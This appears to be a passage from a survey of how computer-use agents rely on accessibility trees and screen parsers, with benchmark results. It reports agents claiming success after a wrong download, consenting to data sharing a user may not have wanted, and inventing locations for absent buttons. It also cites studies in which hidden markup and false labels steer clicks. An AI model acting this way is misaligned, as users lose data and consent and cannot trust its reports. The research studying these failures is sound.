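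Even the whole screen sometimes doesn't show what a button does, because its icon may be generic or may not suggest its function. Zhong, Mallavarapu and Nie (2025), in *Caption*, therefore gave a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the screens from before and after a button press. Seven raters preferred the resulting labels to human-written ones for the same Android buttons 52.2% of the time, and preferred the human-written ones 25.7% of the time. When the other labels came from a language model that saw only the current screen, the raters preferred the new labels 39.5% of the time and the others 34.3%.

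The second margin is much smaller, which suggests that most of the improvement over the human labels came from the language model rather than the extra screen. The study was small, with 402 buttons in the main comparison, and raters agreed only moderately. Raters may also prefer a label that is wrong. Zhong and colleagues used recordings that already contained the next screen. Their full design presses each button to reach that screen, which is fine in a test copy of an app. In the invoice window, however, pressing the bin icon would delete an invoice.

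### The odds for one icon-only button

For an icon-only button to appear correctly in the map, the detector has to place its box and the captioner has to describe it. If the two Screen2AX rates applied to the same button and the errors were independent, the chance of getting both right would be

$$0.654 \times 0.76 \approx 0.50$$

This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different test sets and the errors are probably not independent. A button with an unusual design is likely to be hard both to detect and to describe. If both rates held for the same buttons, the share with both a correct box and a correct description could range from 41.4%, if the errors overlapped as little as possible, to 65.4%, if they overlapped as much as possible.

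The figure also describes a minority of buttons. In the data used to train Screen2AX, 75% of buttons had text on them, and the parser uses that text as the description. If text recognition never failed, the average button would have a chance of

$$0.654 \times (0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.76) \approx 0.61$$

On these numbers, poor boxes do more harm than poor captions. But text recognition sometimes fails. Muryn and colleagues show a Bluetooth icon that the software read as an asterisk. The parser gives priority to any text on a button, so it would use the asterisk as the description without running the captioner.

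### When a flawed map beats the native one

Muryn and colleagues claim in their abstract that Screen2AX improves an agent's performance 2.2-fold over the accessibility data built into Mac applications. They tested this on 166 screenshots. Each task was a short command for a single click, such as opening a menu. GPT-4 received a text map without the screenshot and had to return the number of one element. An answer counted as correct if the centre of that element fell inside the true box.

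| Map given to GPT-4 | Correct element |
|---|---|
| Native accessibility data | 16.9% |
| OmniParser V2 | 28.0% |
| Screen2AX without hierarchy | 30.7% |
| Screen2AX | 33.7% |

33.7 is 2.0 times 16.9, not 2.2 times. Muryn and colleagues keep the figure of 2.2 in a revised abstract on the website of MacPaw, the software company behind the project, but they call it a gain in grounding accuracy and report data from 302 applications instead of 112.

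Either way, the parser's map was about twice as useful as the native map in this test, despite its many errors. An agent can't choose an element that isn't in its map, and only about a third of Mac applications have a complete tree. If the native map of the invoice window contains the two rows but none of the four buttons, an agent relying on it can't download anything. A parser that gets each button right half the time makes a download possible.

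The test doesn't show that a parser should replace a good native map. Muryn and colleagues don't report separate results for applications with complete trees, where the native labels and positions would probably be more accurate than the parser's estimates. Even with Screen2AX, GPT-4 chose the wrong element about two times in three. GPT-4 is also an old model, and it depended on the text map far more than a current model would. On a related set of 172 commands, it found only 6.9% of the targets from the screenshot alone.

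The scoring also favours a map with guesses over one with gaps. The prompt required GPT-4 to return only an element's number, so it could not report that nothing in the map fitted the command. A missing button and a misleading caption therefore each counted as one wrong answer. An agent working on someone's computer could respond to a gap by looking at the screenshot, scrolling or asking the user. It has less reason to do so when the map contains a plausible but wrong button.

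A parser can also fill gaps in a native map without replacing all of it. While collecting training data for agents, *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used OmniParser to estimate the boxes when desktop accessibility trees lacked attributes, as they often did, and on iPhones and iPads, which restrict access to layout information.

A program could also use a parser's boxes to check the native ones, keeping a native element only if its IoU with some parser box was above 0.15. This would remove many invisible elements, because the parser has nothing to detect where they are supposed to be. But that threshold is much too low to confirm a position. Even if the parser had drawn the April Download button perfectly, a native box 17 pixels too far to the right would pass, and a click at its centre would land in the gap before the Delete button. The check would also miss swapped names, because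 it ignores labels. Liu and colleagues found considerable noise in both the native data and the detector's boxes, and added demonstrations by human experts to compensate.

They trained their agents to work from screenshots alone, partly to avoid noisy trees. On a revised version of ScreenSpot, their largest model found 90.0% of desktop icons and other wordless controls, compared with 60.9% for OmniParser V2. The gap was much smaller for desktop targets with text, where the scores were 99.0% and 92.3%. Models that locate elements directly therefore outperform OmniParser V2 most clearly on icons, where it depends on its captioner.

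### Why a wrong description is harder to notice than a blank

The blind users who tried Apple's system had often met unlabelled buttons before, and Zhang and colleagues report that they found it frustrating to know that a control existed without knowing its purpose. But they could tell that a label was missing, and a program can too, by checking which elements have no text. That check misses a share button wrongly labelled "go to home page", because the field has text. The words also make sense, so finding the mistake requires looking at the icon again or seeing what the button does.

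The change from Apple's list of icons to a captioner made this problem worse. An icon outside the list's 38 types had no name, so the gap was visible, but a captioner normally describes every image it receives. OmniParser's captioner was trained on data that included the answer "this is not an icon", but Lu and colleagues describe no equivalent for an icon whose purpose is unclear. The detector's confidence score doesn't help because it applies to the box, not the caption.

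It is also hard to tell from a label's wording whether it is correct. Screen2AX correctly described a back arrow as "Go to the previous page or step", but it gave a data storage icon nearly the same description, "go to the previous". In one task that GPT-4 failed, it had to add a location marker to a map. The parser had found the right button but captioned it "go to next", and GPT-4 clicked a different one.

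## Errors of grouping, order and layering

An agent can press the wrong element even when every element in the map has the right label, role and box. In the invoice window, only the hierarchy shows which row a "Download" button belongs to. On a form, it can show which label names which field. When a dialog opens, it can show which elements are in the dialog and which are behind it.

### One wrong parent

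Suppose the map of the invoice window is correct except that it attaches e6, the Download button for April, to the March row:

- March invoice: Download (e3), Delete (e4), Download (e6)
- April invoice: Delete (e7)

A user asks for the March invoice, and the agent finds two buttons labelled "Download" in the March row. If it chooses the wrong one, e6, the program saves the April invoice and shows its usual "Download complete" message, so the agent reports success. It would have to open the file, or read a file name that includes the month, to discover the mistake.

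A request for the April invoice is more likely to expose the fault, because the April row now has no Download button, and an agent that notices this can check the screenshot. In the earlier example, the two Download buttons had swapped parents, so each row still had one Download and one Delete button, and the agent had no such clue.

### Spacing rules and learned grouping

A screen parser starts with separate boxes and must group them. One way is to use spacing rules, which Muryn and colleagues tried as a baseline for Screen2AX. Under their rules, two elements belong to the same column if the vertical gap between them is less than 1.25 times the height of the shorter one and their left or right edges are less than 40 pixels apart. A similar rule forms rows.

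In the invoice window, the two Download buttons have the same left edge and are 16 pixels apart, under the limit of 1.25 × 24 = 30, so the rule puts them in one column. But March's Download and Delete buttons are also level with each other and 16 pixels apart, so they look just as much like a row. A person can tell from the invoice names on the left that the rows matter, but the spacing of the buttons alone doesn't show this. Muryn and colleagues report that their rules had 15 adjustable values that needed tuning by hand for each application.

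The alternative is to train a model on existing hierarchies. *Screen Parsing* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapts a method for analysing the grammar of sentences. Its model builds a tree step by step, at each step opening a new group, attaching an element to the current group or closing the group. For the invoice window, it should open a group for March, attach the first Download and Delete buttons, close the group and open another for April. If it closed the March group one step late, after attaching the next Download button, it would produce the faulty tree above.

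Training such a model requires good hierarchies, which are scarce. Wu and colleagues had 130,000 iPhone screens, but only about 40,000 came with a suitable hierarchy.

Screen2AX treats grouping as another detection problem. Its second detector draws boxes around groups, much as the first does around buttons. Developers group elements in different ways, and Muryn and colleagues found that their model had learned this inconsistency, sometimes grouping similar elements differently within one window.

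### Scoring a hierarchy

Edge-based F1 is the F1 score from the previous section, computed on edges (links between a parent and a child) instead of boxes. The correct invoice tree has six edges, two from the window to its rows and four from the rows to their buttons. The faulty tree also has six, of which five are correct, so precision, recall and F1 are all 5/6, or 0.83. A stricter version counts only edges that end in a leaf, an element with no children. Three of the four leaf edges are correct, so this F1 is 0.75.

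Graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into the other:

$$\text{GED}(g_1, g_2) = \min_{(d_1, \dots, d_k) \in P(g_1, g_2)} \sum_{i=1}^{k} c(d_i)$$

Here $P(g_1, g_2)$ contains every series of edits that turns $g_1$ into $g_2$, and $c(d_i)$ is the cost of one edit. Wu and colleagues set it to 1 for adding or deleting a node or an edge. Repairing the invoice tree means deleting the edge from March to e6 and adding one from April to e6, so the distance is 2.

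A third measure, container match, compares the members of each group using IoU. The faulty March row has three buttons, two of which belong there, so it scores 2/3. The April row scores 1/2 and the window scores 1, for an average of 0.72.

Both papers compared hand-written rules with a learned model. Each cell gives the score for the rules first:

| Screens | Edge F1 | Leaf-edge F1 | Container match |
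|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone (Wu and colleagues) | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.52, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Android (Wu and colleagues) | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.47, 0.64 | 0.43, 0.74 |
| Mac (Muryn and colleagues) | 0.67, 0.77 | 0.25, 0.31 | 0.24, 0.55 |

The learned models did better almost everywhere, though the phone comparison is a little unfair to the rules, which came from Apple's Screen Recognition and were designed to create convenient groups for a screen reader, not to reproduce each app's own hierarchy. Wu and colleagues also found that their model got worse on screens with more than 32 elements, while the rules performed about the same.

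Screen2AX (Muryn et al.) reports an edge F1 of 77% in its abstract, while the revised abstract on MacPaw's website gives 79%. The leaf-edge score of 31% matters more to an agent, because leaf edges connect individual buttons to their rows. That score is also hard to reconcile with the 77%. If both scores counted the same edges, leaf edges could make up at most a third of the total, even if every other edge were right. But the training data had about 45 elements per screenshot, not counting plain text, and about 38 groups, which suggests that leaf edges should make up more than half.

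The graph edit distances are even less informative. They were 219 for the rules and 200 for the learned model. But when the calculation took more than ten seconds, Muryn and colleagues used the number of edges in the correct tree instead. The tree for an average Mac screen has about 190 edges, so the distances may mostly reflect the size of the screens.

### Why a high score can hide a harmful error

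On a Mac screen with 192 elements, a tree with one wrong parent would have an edge F1 of about 99.5%. But if that element is a Download button in a list of invoices, the agent can download the wrong file.

The measures also give every edge equal weight. Suppose a parser puts all four invoice buttons in the right rows but wraps the two rows in an extra container called "table". The extra container wouldn't harm an agent, but the tree now has seven edges, only four of which match the correct six. Its F1 is therefore 0.62, worse than the 0.83 for the tree that leads to the wrong download. Wu and colleagues remove redundant containers before scoring, which would avoid this penalty. A more useful test for agents would measure how often a button ends up in a group where its label means something different.

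Screen2AX's hierarchy helped an agent slightly. On the 172 Mac commands from ScreenSpot, GPT-4 chose the right element 36.6% of the time with the hierarchy and 34.3% without it, a difference of four commands. Each command needed only one click, and probably few required telling identical buttons apart.

### Rebuilding groups for blind users

A flat reading order can also break up groups. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure*, tested TalkBack, Android's screen reader, on 50 pages from ten popular Chinese apps. On 17 pages, it left a group, such as a product card, partway through and returned to it later. One blind user described hearing "the 19th" without knowing the month. An agent that reads a map line by line can face the same problem.

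Their own screen reader, SeeR, rebuilds the groups first. It drops invisible and duplicate nodes, then forms a group wherever one box encloses others or several elements share a parent. It groups the remaining elements by alignment. Neighbours in a row, for example, must have similar heights, level top edges and a small gap between them. A language model then shortens long labels and writes missing ones, using the surrounding elements as context. An icon labelled only "button" might be relabelled "Open shopping cart".

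The language model doesn't change the groups, so an element placed under the wrong parent can get the wrong label. If April's Download button had no name and was mistakenly grouped into the March row, the model might label it "Download the March invoice".

Hu and colleagues tested SeeR's grouping by checking, for every pair of elements on a page, whether SeeR and human annotators had grouped them together. Precision was 99.6%, recall was 71.1% and average F1 was 76.9%, so SeeR rarely joined unrelated elements but often left related ones apart. The researchers preferred this kind of error because a missing group makes users take extra steps, while a false group misleads them. The same preference makes sense for agents, because an agent can more easily notice that a button hasn't been assigned to a row than that it has been assigned to the wrong one.

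The precision figure may overstate how well SeeR groups elements, though, because a pair counts as grouped if the two elements share any group at all. If the annotators had marked the whole invoice list as a group as well as each row, March's Delete and April's Download would already count as grouped, so moving April's Download into the March row would not lower SeeR's precision.

SeeR's hierarchy also left out 14.8% of the actions that annotators had found on the pages, compared with 12.2% for TalkBack. In travel apps, which often rely on embedded web pages, it left out nearly a third. Its labels were more informative: 5.1% of the items that SeeR read out were uninformative, compared with 28.8% for TalkBack. But annotators judged labels on whether they were informative, so a plausible but wrong label could pass.

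Ten blind participants then tried both screen readers. They completed 36 of 37 tasks with SeeR, averaging 38 seconds per task, and 34 with TalkBack, averaging 58 seconds. An agent that receives the whole page at once wouldn't save this time, but it could still benefit from knowing which elements belong together.

### Recognising groups in a screenshot

An agent that works only from screenshots has no hierarchy to read and must recognise the groups itself. *UI-Vision* (Nayak, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 311 descriptions of screen regions, such as "Formatting Tools", from 77 desktop platforms. For each one, the model had to draw a box around the region, which contained five to ten elements.

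The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached an average IoU of only 30.8%. CogAgent and SeeClick, both trained specifically to operate interfaces, scored 6.2% and 5.1%. Nayak and colleagues suggest that such training concentrates on clicking single elements. Some models fell back on choosing a small element whose text matched a word in the description. A language model proposed the reference regions and people checked them, but a toolbar can have more than one reasonable boundary. Some low scores may therefore reflect disagreement about where a region ends.

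These are old models, and newer ones are much better at finding single elements, but relations between neighbours remain difficult. In another part of the benchmark, a model had to find an element from its position, such as the one directly above the "Exit" button. The model in *POINTS-GUI-G* (2026) answered 30.9% of these correctly, compared with 63.2% when the query named the element. The best scores in the original paper were 14.9% and 31.4%.

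### Dialogs in a flattened tree

Developers often flatten an accessibility tree before giving it to an agent. Each element gets one line with its role, text, position and size, but no parent. For the invoice window, the agent can still recover the rows from the boxes, because a Download button at y = 148 must be in the April row, which runs from 140 to 180. The boxes aren't enough for a dialog, because it overlaps elements of the page behind it and overlapping boxes don't show which element is in front.

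*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to book a flight on a page covered by a privacy dialog. With the flattened accessibility tree, the agent tried to change the departure airport behind the dialog, and the dialog stayed open. With a screenshot, it recognised the dialog but clicked in the wrong place.

The program compares the current list of elements with the previous one. If new elements appear while the rest of the screen stays the same, it treats them as a possible dialog and adds points for features such as a dialog role or a button called "OK", "Cancel" or "Delete". If it has no earlier view, it looks for words such as "cookie". It then lists the dialog under its own heading, removes duplicates, shortens long text and sorts the remaining elements into regions.

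With the new list, the agent got past the privacy dialog by consenting to share data with third parties and transfer it across borders, which the user might not have wanted. The rules could also misfire on a new invoice row with its own Delete button, because it adds new elements to an otherwise unchanged screen.

Takeshita and colleagues tested the program on 358 OSWorld tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model. The share of tasks completed in at least one of two attempts rose from 15.6% to 20.7%, even though the new lists used 22% as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads) as the old ones.

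Separating dialogs alone lowered success to 13.4%. According to Takeshita and colleagues, the agent handled the dialogs but often failed later in the task. Removing redundancy alone left success at 15.6%, and only sorting elements into regions gave 13.4%. So the combination helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much failure came from confusion about dialogs.

### What trimming removes

A long web page can fill tens of thousands of tokens even as an accessibility tree, so some developers remove the parts that seem irrelevant. Parent elements are easy to lose this way because nobody needs to click on them. If a program kept the four invoice buttons but dropped the two row lines, the agent would see two Download buttons with nothing to show which invoice each belonged to.

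*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to choose which numbered lines of the tree to keep at each step. A larger model then acted on the shortened tree, where a short note marked each gap. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4.1 as the larger model. The agents attempted 330 routine office tasks from WorkArena and 381 of the 812 tasks in WebArena, which cover a range of websites.

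| Tree given to GPT-4.1 | WorkArena | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full, up to 40,000 tokens | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| Cut off after 5,000 tokens | 44.5% | 29.1% |
| Trimmed by GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Trimmed by GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 39.6% |

The standard errors are about 2.5 points, so GPT-5-mini's trimming had no clear effect on success, even though it removed more than half of the tree. Cutting off the bottom of the page clearly lowered success. With GPT-5-mini doing the trimming, the success rate of a weaker main model, Qwen3-235B, rose from 27.0% to 38.2% on WorkArena, but trimming did not help it on WebArena.

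Agents with similar average results can fail in different ways. On WorkArena, Kerboua and colleagues found 15 tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the full tree but failed after GPT-4.1-mini had trimmed it. In one, the agent had to order an iPad mini with particular options. The trimmed tree included the product but not the "Preview" button that opened the options, so the agent kept scrolling to look for them until it ran out of steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the main model, the agent answered questions about some charts in one step when it had the full tree. Trimming removed the chart values, which the page stored as image descriptions, so the agent left the correct page to look for them elsewhere.

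Kerboua and colleagues also tried keeping the identifier and role of each removed line, which let an agent see that a button existed but not what it was for. The success rate on WorkArena was 53.9%, compared with 51.5% when GPT-4.1-mini removed the lines completely, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The tree shrank by only 22%, which saved too little to cover the cost of running the second model.

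## How an agent chooses an element, and how a wrong label changes the choice

After a program has built and trimmed the map, the agent has to pick one element. It compares its goal, such as downloading the April invoice, with up to four kinds of evidence about each candidate: its label, role, position (including the group it belongs to) and appearance. A text-only agent can't see appearance, and a screenshot-only agent has to infer labels and roles from the image because it doesn't get them from a map.

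A simple model of the choice scores each element $e$ on each kind of evidence and picks the highest weighted total:

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e} \left( w_L L(e) + w_R R(e) + w_P P(e) + w_A A(e) \right)$$

Here $L(e)$ is 1 if the label fits the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and $R$, $P$ and $A$ do the same for role, position and appearance. The weights set how much each kind of evidence counts. A language model doesn't explicitly calculate this sum, and how much it relies on each kind of evidence probably varies from screen to screen, but the formula helps show when a wrong label changes the choice.

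### A bin icon labelled "Download"

In the earlier example, a developer copied the Download button to make the Delete button and changed only the icon. The April row now has two buttons labelled "Download": e6, which shows an arrow, and e7, which shows a bin.

To an agent that sees only text, the two buttons have the same label, role and row. It might choose the first one, which happens to be right, or guess. It could also compare the April row with the March row, but programs usually draw every row with the same code, so the March row probably has the same fault.

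A screenshot breaks the tie. The arrow fits the goal and the bin doesn't, so the agent chooses e6 as long as it gives appearance any weight, even if it doesn't realize that e7's label is wrong.

The choice is harder if the labels are swapped, so that e6 says "Delete" and e7 says "Download":

| Element | Label | Icon | Score from text alone | Score with the screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e6 | Delete | arrow | $w_R + w_P$ | $w_R + w_P + w_A$ |
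| e7 | Download | bin | $w_L + w_R + w_P$ | $w_L + w_R + w_P$ |

As before, the text-only agent chooses e7 and deletes the invoice. The agent with the screenshot sees the bin icon but makes the same mistake if $w_L$ is greater than $w_A$. To avoid the mistake, it has to give the icon more weight than the word, or stop and ask.

The scores are the same if e6 has no label, since a blank doesn't match "Download" either. A missing label combined with a wrong one can therefore do as much harm as two swapped labels. Missing labels are common. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found descriptions on only 57.27% of the elements that needed them in their newer Android dataset.

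### How much agents rely on descriptions

An early test suggests that agents rely heavily on labels. In 2024, Lu and colleagues built SeeAssign, a set of 112 tasks, to test whether GPT-4V could match an instruction, such as "click on the minimize button", to one of the numbered boxes OmniParser had drawn on a screenshot. They made sure every target had a box, so a missed element could not cause a failure. GPT-4V did each task with and without a list of the text and icon descriptions for the boxes.

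| Boxes on the screen | Correct without descriptions | Correct with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10 to 40 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| More than 40 | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| All tasks | 70.5% | 93.8% |

The descriptions raised the number of correct answers from 79 to 105 and helped most on crowded screens. GPT-4V is outdated, and current models read icons far better. But a model must rely on descriptions to benefit from them, so it can also follow a wrong one.

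Text in a page's code can determine whether an agent clicks an element. Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied an Austrian news site and gave agents tasks on it, such as taking out a subscription. The agents used Browser Use, an open-source framework that relies heavily on the page's document tree. They could reach the subscription page through a "Subscribe" link in the header or through banner advertisements at the sides. The researchers changed how the banners were built and counted how many of each model's ten runs included a click on a banner.

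| Banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Order Now" drawn into the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real button placed over the picture | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Description in accessibility attributes | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Description as text placed off the screen | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The off-screen text had the largest effect, even though nobody looking at the page would see it. All three models used the same framework, so they presumably all received the accessibility attributes, but Gemini clicked every time and Claude never did.

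OpenAI's Operator, which works from screenshots, used the header link in all ten runs, whether the banner's button was drawn or real. The header link and the banner were both good choices, so the banner clicks weren't mistakes, and Operator may have seen the banners and still used the link. The experiment shows what attracted clicks on one site with models from 2025. It didn't measure how often markup leads an agent to the wrong place.

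### Experiments that make the text wrong on purpose

In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to testing the swapped invoice labels. They left screenshots of real web pages unchanged but replaced one element's text in the page's structure with other plausible words from the same page. In one example, the screenshot showed "Reservations" while the structure said "Budget Truck". The model had to choose which text the element displayed.

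A wrong answer could simply mean that the model had misread the screenshot, so they also asked each question with the screenshot alone. Let $C$ be the set of questions that a model answered correctly from the screenshot, and let $b_i$ be the false text for question $i$. The perception-fusion gap is the share of those questions on which the model switched to the false text once it also had the structure:

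$$\text{PFG} = \frac{|\{\, i \in C : \text{answer}_i = b_i \,\}|}{|C|}$$

OpenAI's gpt-5.4 read 93% of the 120 elements correctly from the screenshot, but its gap was 51%, meaning that it gave the false text for about half the elements it could read. The other six models had gaps between 30% and 75%. Two people given the same screenshots and structure followed the false text 3% of the time.

For one open model, the researchers also blanked out the false words in the model's input. This changed 63% of the wrong answers back to match the screenshot, compared with 3% when they blanked out the same number of random words. So the model was mostly copying one piece of text, and the rest of the structure mattered little.

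The effect on clicks was larger. In an Android emulator and a set of simple web tasks, the agent had to click the element with a given label, and the researchers swapped that element's text with another's. Three open models chose the wrong element on 91% to 100% of these tasks, compared with at most 5% when the text matched the screenshot.

Much of this depends on how the agent has to name its target. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same conflicts and changed only the form of its answer:

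| How the model named its target | Followed the false text |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | 11% |
| Element identifier | 64% |
| Number in the list of elements | 90% |
| Text label | 98% |

A model that has to answer with a label or a list number must choose from the corrupted list, even if it has read the screenshot correctly. Answering with coordinates avoids the list, but this model missed 43% of its targets that way even without any conflict. Two models trained to give coordinates, UGround and Aguvis, followed the false text on only 2% to 7% of tasks. UGround still clicked the wrong place on 36% of the phone tasks, mostly because it missed about 23% of them even without any conflict.

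Telling a model to trust the screenshot works better for questions than for clicks. A prompt saying that the screenshot was the authoritative source reduced gpt-5.4's gap from 51% to 5%. In the web clicking tasks, four open models given a similar prompt still clicked the falsely named element 92% to 97% of the time. These results aren't directly comparable because gpt-5.4 was not in the clicking test.

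The artificial swaps might be harsher than the errors on real pages, so the researchers also collected 225 mismatches that already existed on 38 live websites. Where a hidden description or tooltip differed from the visible words, four open models followed the hidden text at most 8% of the time. Where the structure held an outdated value, such as an old reading from a clock or price ticker, they followed it 38% to 88% of the time, though there were only 42 such examples. False text seems to mislead most when it is a plausible value for what the agent is looking for. The label "Download" is very plausible on a button beside an invoice, and an icon-only button has no visible words to contradict it.

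None of these tests quite covers the bin icon. The tests with icons asked the model what type of element it was looking at, such as an icon or a text label, and the more capable general models followed the screenshot on 80% to 98% of the phone examples. That is encouraging, but recognising an icon is easier than deciding that a bin means Delete when the map labels it "Download". The newest model tested was gpt-5.4, and no published experiment appears to have repeated the swap on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

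### Distractors, absent elements and near misses

Agents also choose wrongly when nobody has tampered with the text. Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, built a benchmark called GUI-HalluBench to measure two such errors. In about 40% of its 2,000 tasks, the screen contains a distractor, such as a "Table Tennis" icon when the task is to find "Tennis". In the rest, the target isn't on the screen. Asked to find a PowerPoint icon that isn't there, for example, many models give a made-up but believable location instead of answering that there isn't one.

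The benchmark also asks each model to list every element on the screen with its box, which is the work of a screen parser. These are some of the results on English screens:

| Model | Elements found when listing the screen | Correct despite a distractor | Refused when the target was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.2% | 62.2% | 67.8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 37.4% | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 35.7% | 50.7% | 71.6% |
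| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 47.2% | 69.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 4.8% | 50.8% | 41.1% |

Zhang, Jing and colleagues found that models that were better at listing elements tended to make fewer of both mistakes, and concluded that poor parsing contributes to them. The correlation is weak support for that, since a better model would probably do better at everything. GPT-4o also doesn't fit the pattern well, because it found only a tenth of the elements but refused more often when the target was absent than GUI-Owl, which found over a third.

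A stronger test is to improve the parsing and see whether the choices improve. When the researchers told four models to list the elements before choosing one, average scores rose by only 1.5 to 2.6 points. But the prompt also told the models to output only the final coordinates, so they may never have written the list. Further training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 66.0% to 73.0% and greatly improved its parsing. But that training also included examples of distractors and absent targets, so the gain doesn't show how much the better parsing contributed.

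An agent can also choose the right element but click just outside it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, placed icons at random on Windows wallpapers so that they knew where every icon was. They sorted the errors of two small models into near misses, clicks close to a different icon, and clicks close to nothing, and found many near misses. On the ScreenSpot benchmark, one of the models, ShowUI-2B, hit 75.9% of its targets and came within 0.05 of another 8.6%, on a scale where the screen is 1 unit wide, so more than a third of its misses were that close.

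A click counted as a near miss can still do harm. A click in the middle of April's Delete button is 28 pixels from the edge of the Download button, or 0.035 of the width of the 800-pixel window. The sorting procedure checks the distance to the target before it checks any other icon, so with a limit of 0.05 it would count this click as a near miss.

Tao and colleagues also looked at whether the model's confidence gives such errors away. These models write coordinates as digits, and for each digit they give a score to all ten possibilities, $v_0$ to $v_9$. The researchers combined the highest score, $m$, with the average slopes on either side of it to get a "peak sharpness score". When the highest score isn't at 0 or 9, most of the terms cancel and their formula reduces to

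$$\text{PSS} = m\left(m - \frac{v_0 + v_9}{2}\right)$$

Tao and colleagues meant the score to capture how smoothly the values fall away from the peak, but it leaves out the digits next to the peak. It is better read as a measure of how strongly the model favours one digit. For ShowUI-2B, the score averaged 0.59 on correct answers, 0.54 on near misses and 0.40 on other errors. The difference between correct answers and near misses was not statistically significant, so Tao and colleagues conclude that the model had usually recognised the right icon and was just as confident when it missed. The scores for other errors also overlap heavily with those for correct answers, because the standard deviations are about 0.3.

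On crowded professional screens, choosing the wrong element seems to be the bigger problem. In *BAMI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues examined 50 errors that the model TianXi-Action-7B made on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software. For each error, they hid random parts of the screenshot 300 times and recorded where the model's predictions landed. If the predictions clustered around several elements, the model could not reliably choose between them.

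| Type of error | Errors out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Drawn to a similar or misleading element | 27 |
| Right element, but the position was off | 10 |
| Did not recognise the target | 7 |
| Other | 6 |

They blame the first type partly on the way models learn to write coordinates. If the correct value is 789, then 189 has one wrong digit and 801 has three, so training may penalize 189 less, even though it is 600 pixels away and 801 is only 12. This could explain why some predictions land far from the target, but not why they land on an element that looks similar.

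Their remedy was to zoom in gradually and have another model choose among several candidates, which raised accuracy from 51.9% to 57.8%.

### Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G

ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 tasks, each with a high-resolution screenshot and an instruction. An answer is correct if the model's chosen point falls inside the target's box. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSWorld-G, which has 564 tasks on ordinary desktop screens. These tasks test matching text, recognising icons, understanding layout and placing the cursor precisely, for instance between two characters. In 54 of them, the target isn't on the screen.

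In that 2025 paper, the best model scored 47.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro and the best on OSWorld-G scored 62.9%. Scores are now much higher:

| System (2026) | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | not reported |
| GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 | 87.9% | not listed here |
| GroundCascade | 85.3% | 88.4% (510 tasks, reworded) |
| GroundAnything | 76.0% | 81.2% |
| SPARK | 75.9% | 77.8% |

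The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GroundCascade come from *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026). The system uses one model to predict a location on the full screenshot and again on an enlarged crop, then uses a second model if the two predictions disagree. *GroundAnything* (2026) describes a faster model for locating things in images generally. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes SPARK, which guides a model towards the parts of the screen worth inspecting.

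Zooming in can cause errors, because a crop can cut out the toolbar or panel that identifies a button. On ScreenSpot-Pro, zooming corrected 184 wrong answers from the main model in GroundCascade but made 42 right answers wrong.

The best OSWorld-G score in the table is not comparable with the older ones, because GroundCascade used clearer instructions, such as describing a filter button as an icon of a funnel, and left out the 54 tasks with no valid target. Those tasks matter for safety, because an agent that can't tell when an element is absent will click something else. In the 2025 paper, eight of the 13 models refused none of these tasks, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused 38.9%.

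Neither benchmark gives the model a false label. GPT-6 Astra's score means that it misses about one target in 14 when given a correct instruction and the true screenshot. The score doesn't show what the model would do if a map labeled the bin as the Download button.

### Pixels, maps or both

One way to keep a wrong label from overriding a correct screenshot is to give the agent no labels. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should look at the screen and click on it, as people do. The screen shows what the designers meant users to see, whereas maps are often incomplete or wrong and take time to extract. A page's full code can also use up to ten times as many tokens as a screenshot.

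Gou and colleagues trained a model called UGround on 10 million elements to find a described element in a screenshot. A separate planner decides what to do and writes the description, such as "the search bar at the top of the page". They compared this with agents that chose from a text list of elements or from numbered boxes. These are the results with GPT-4 as the planner:

| Benchmark and measure | Text list | Numbered boxes | UGround |
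|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-Mind2Web, correct elements | 42.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% |
| AndroidControl, correct steps | 42.1% | not tested | 46.2% |
| AndroidWorld, completed tasks | 30.6% | 25.4% | 31.0% |
| Mind2Web-Live, completed tasks | 21.1% | not tested | 23.1% |

Agents using UGround do only slightly better than agents using text lists, and on Mind2Web-Live with GPT-4o as the planner they do worse, completing 19.2% of tasks while the text-based agent completed 22.1%. The results show that an agent can work without a text list, but not that using one makes it perform worse.

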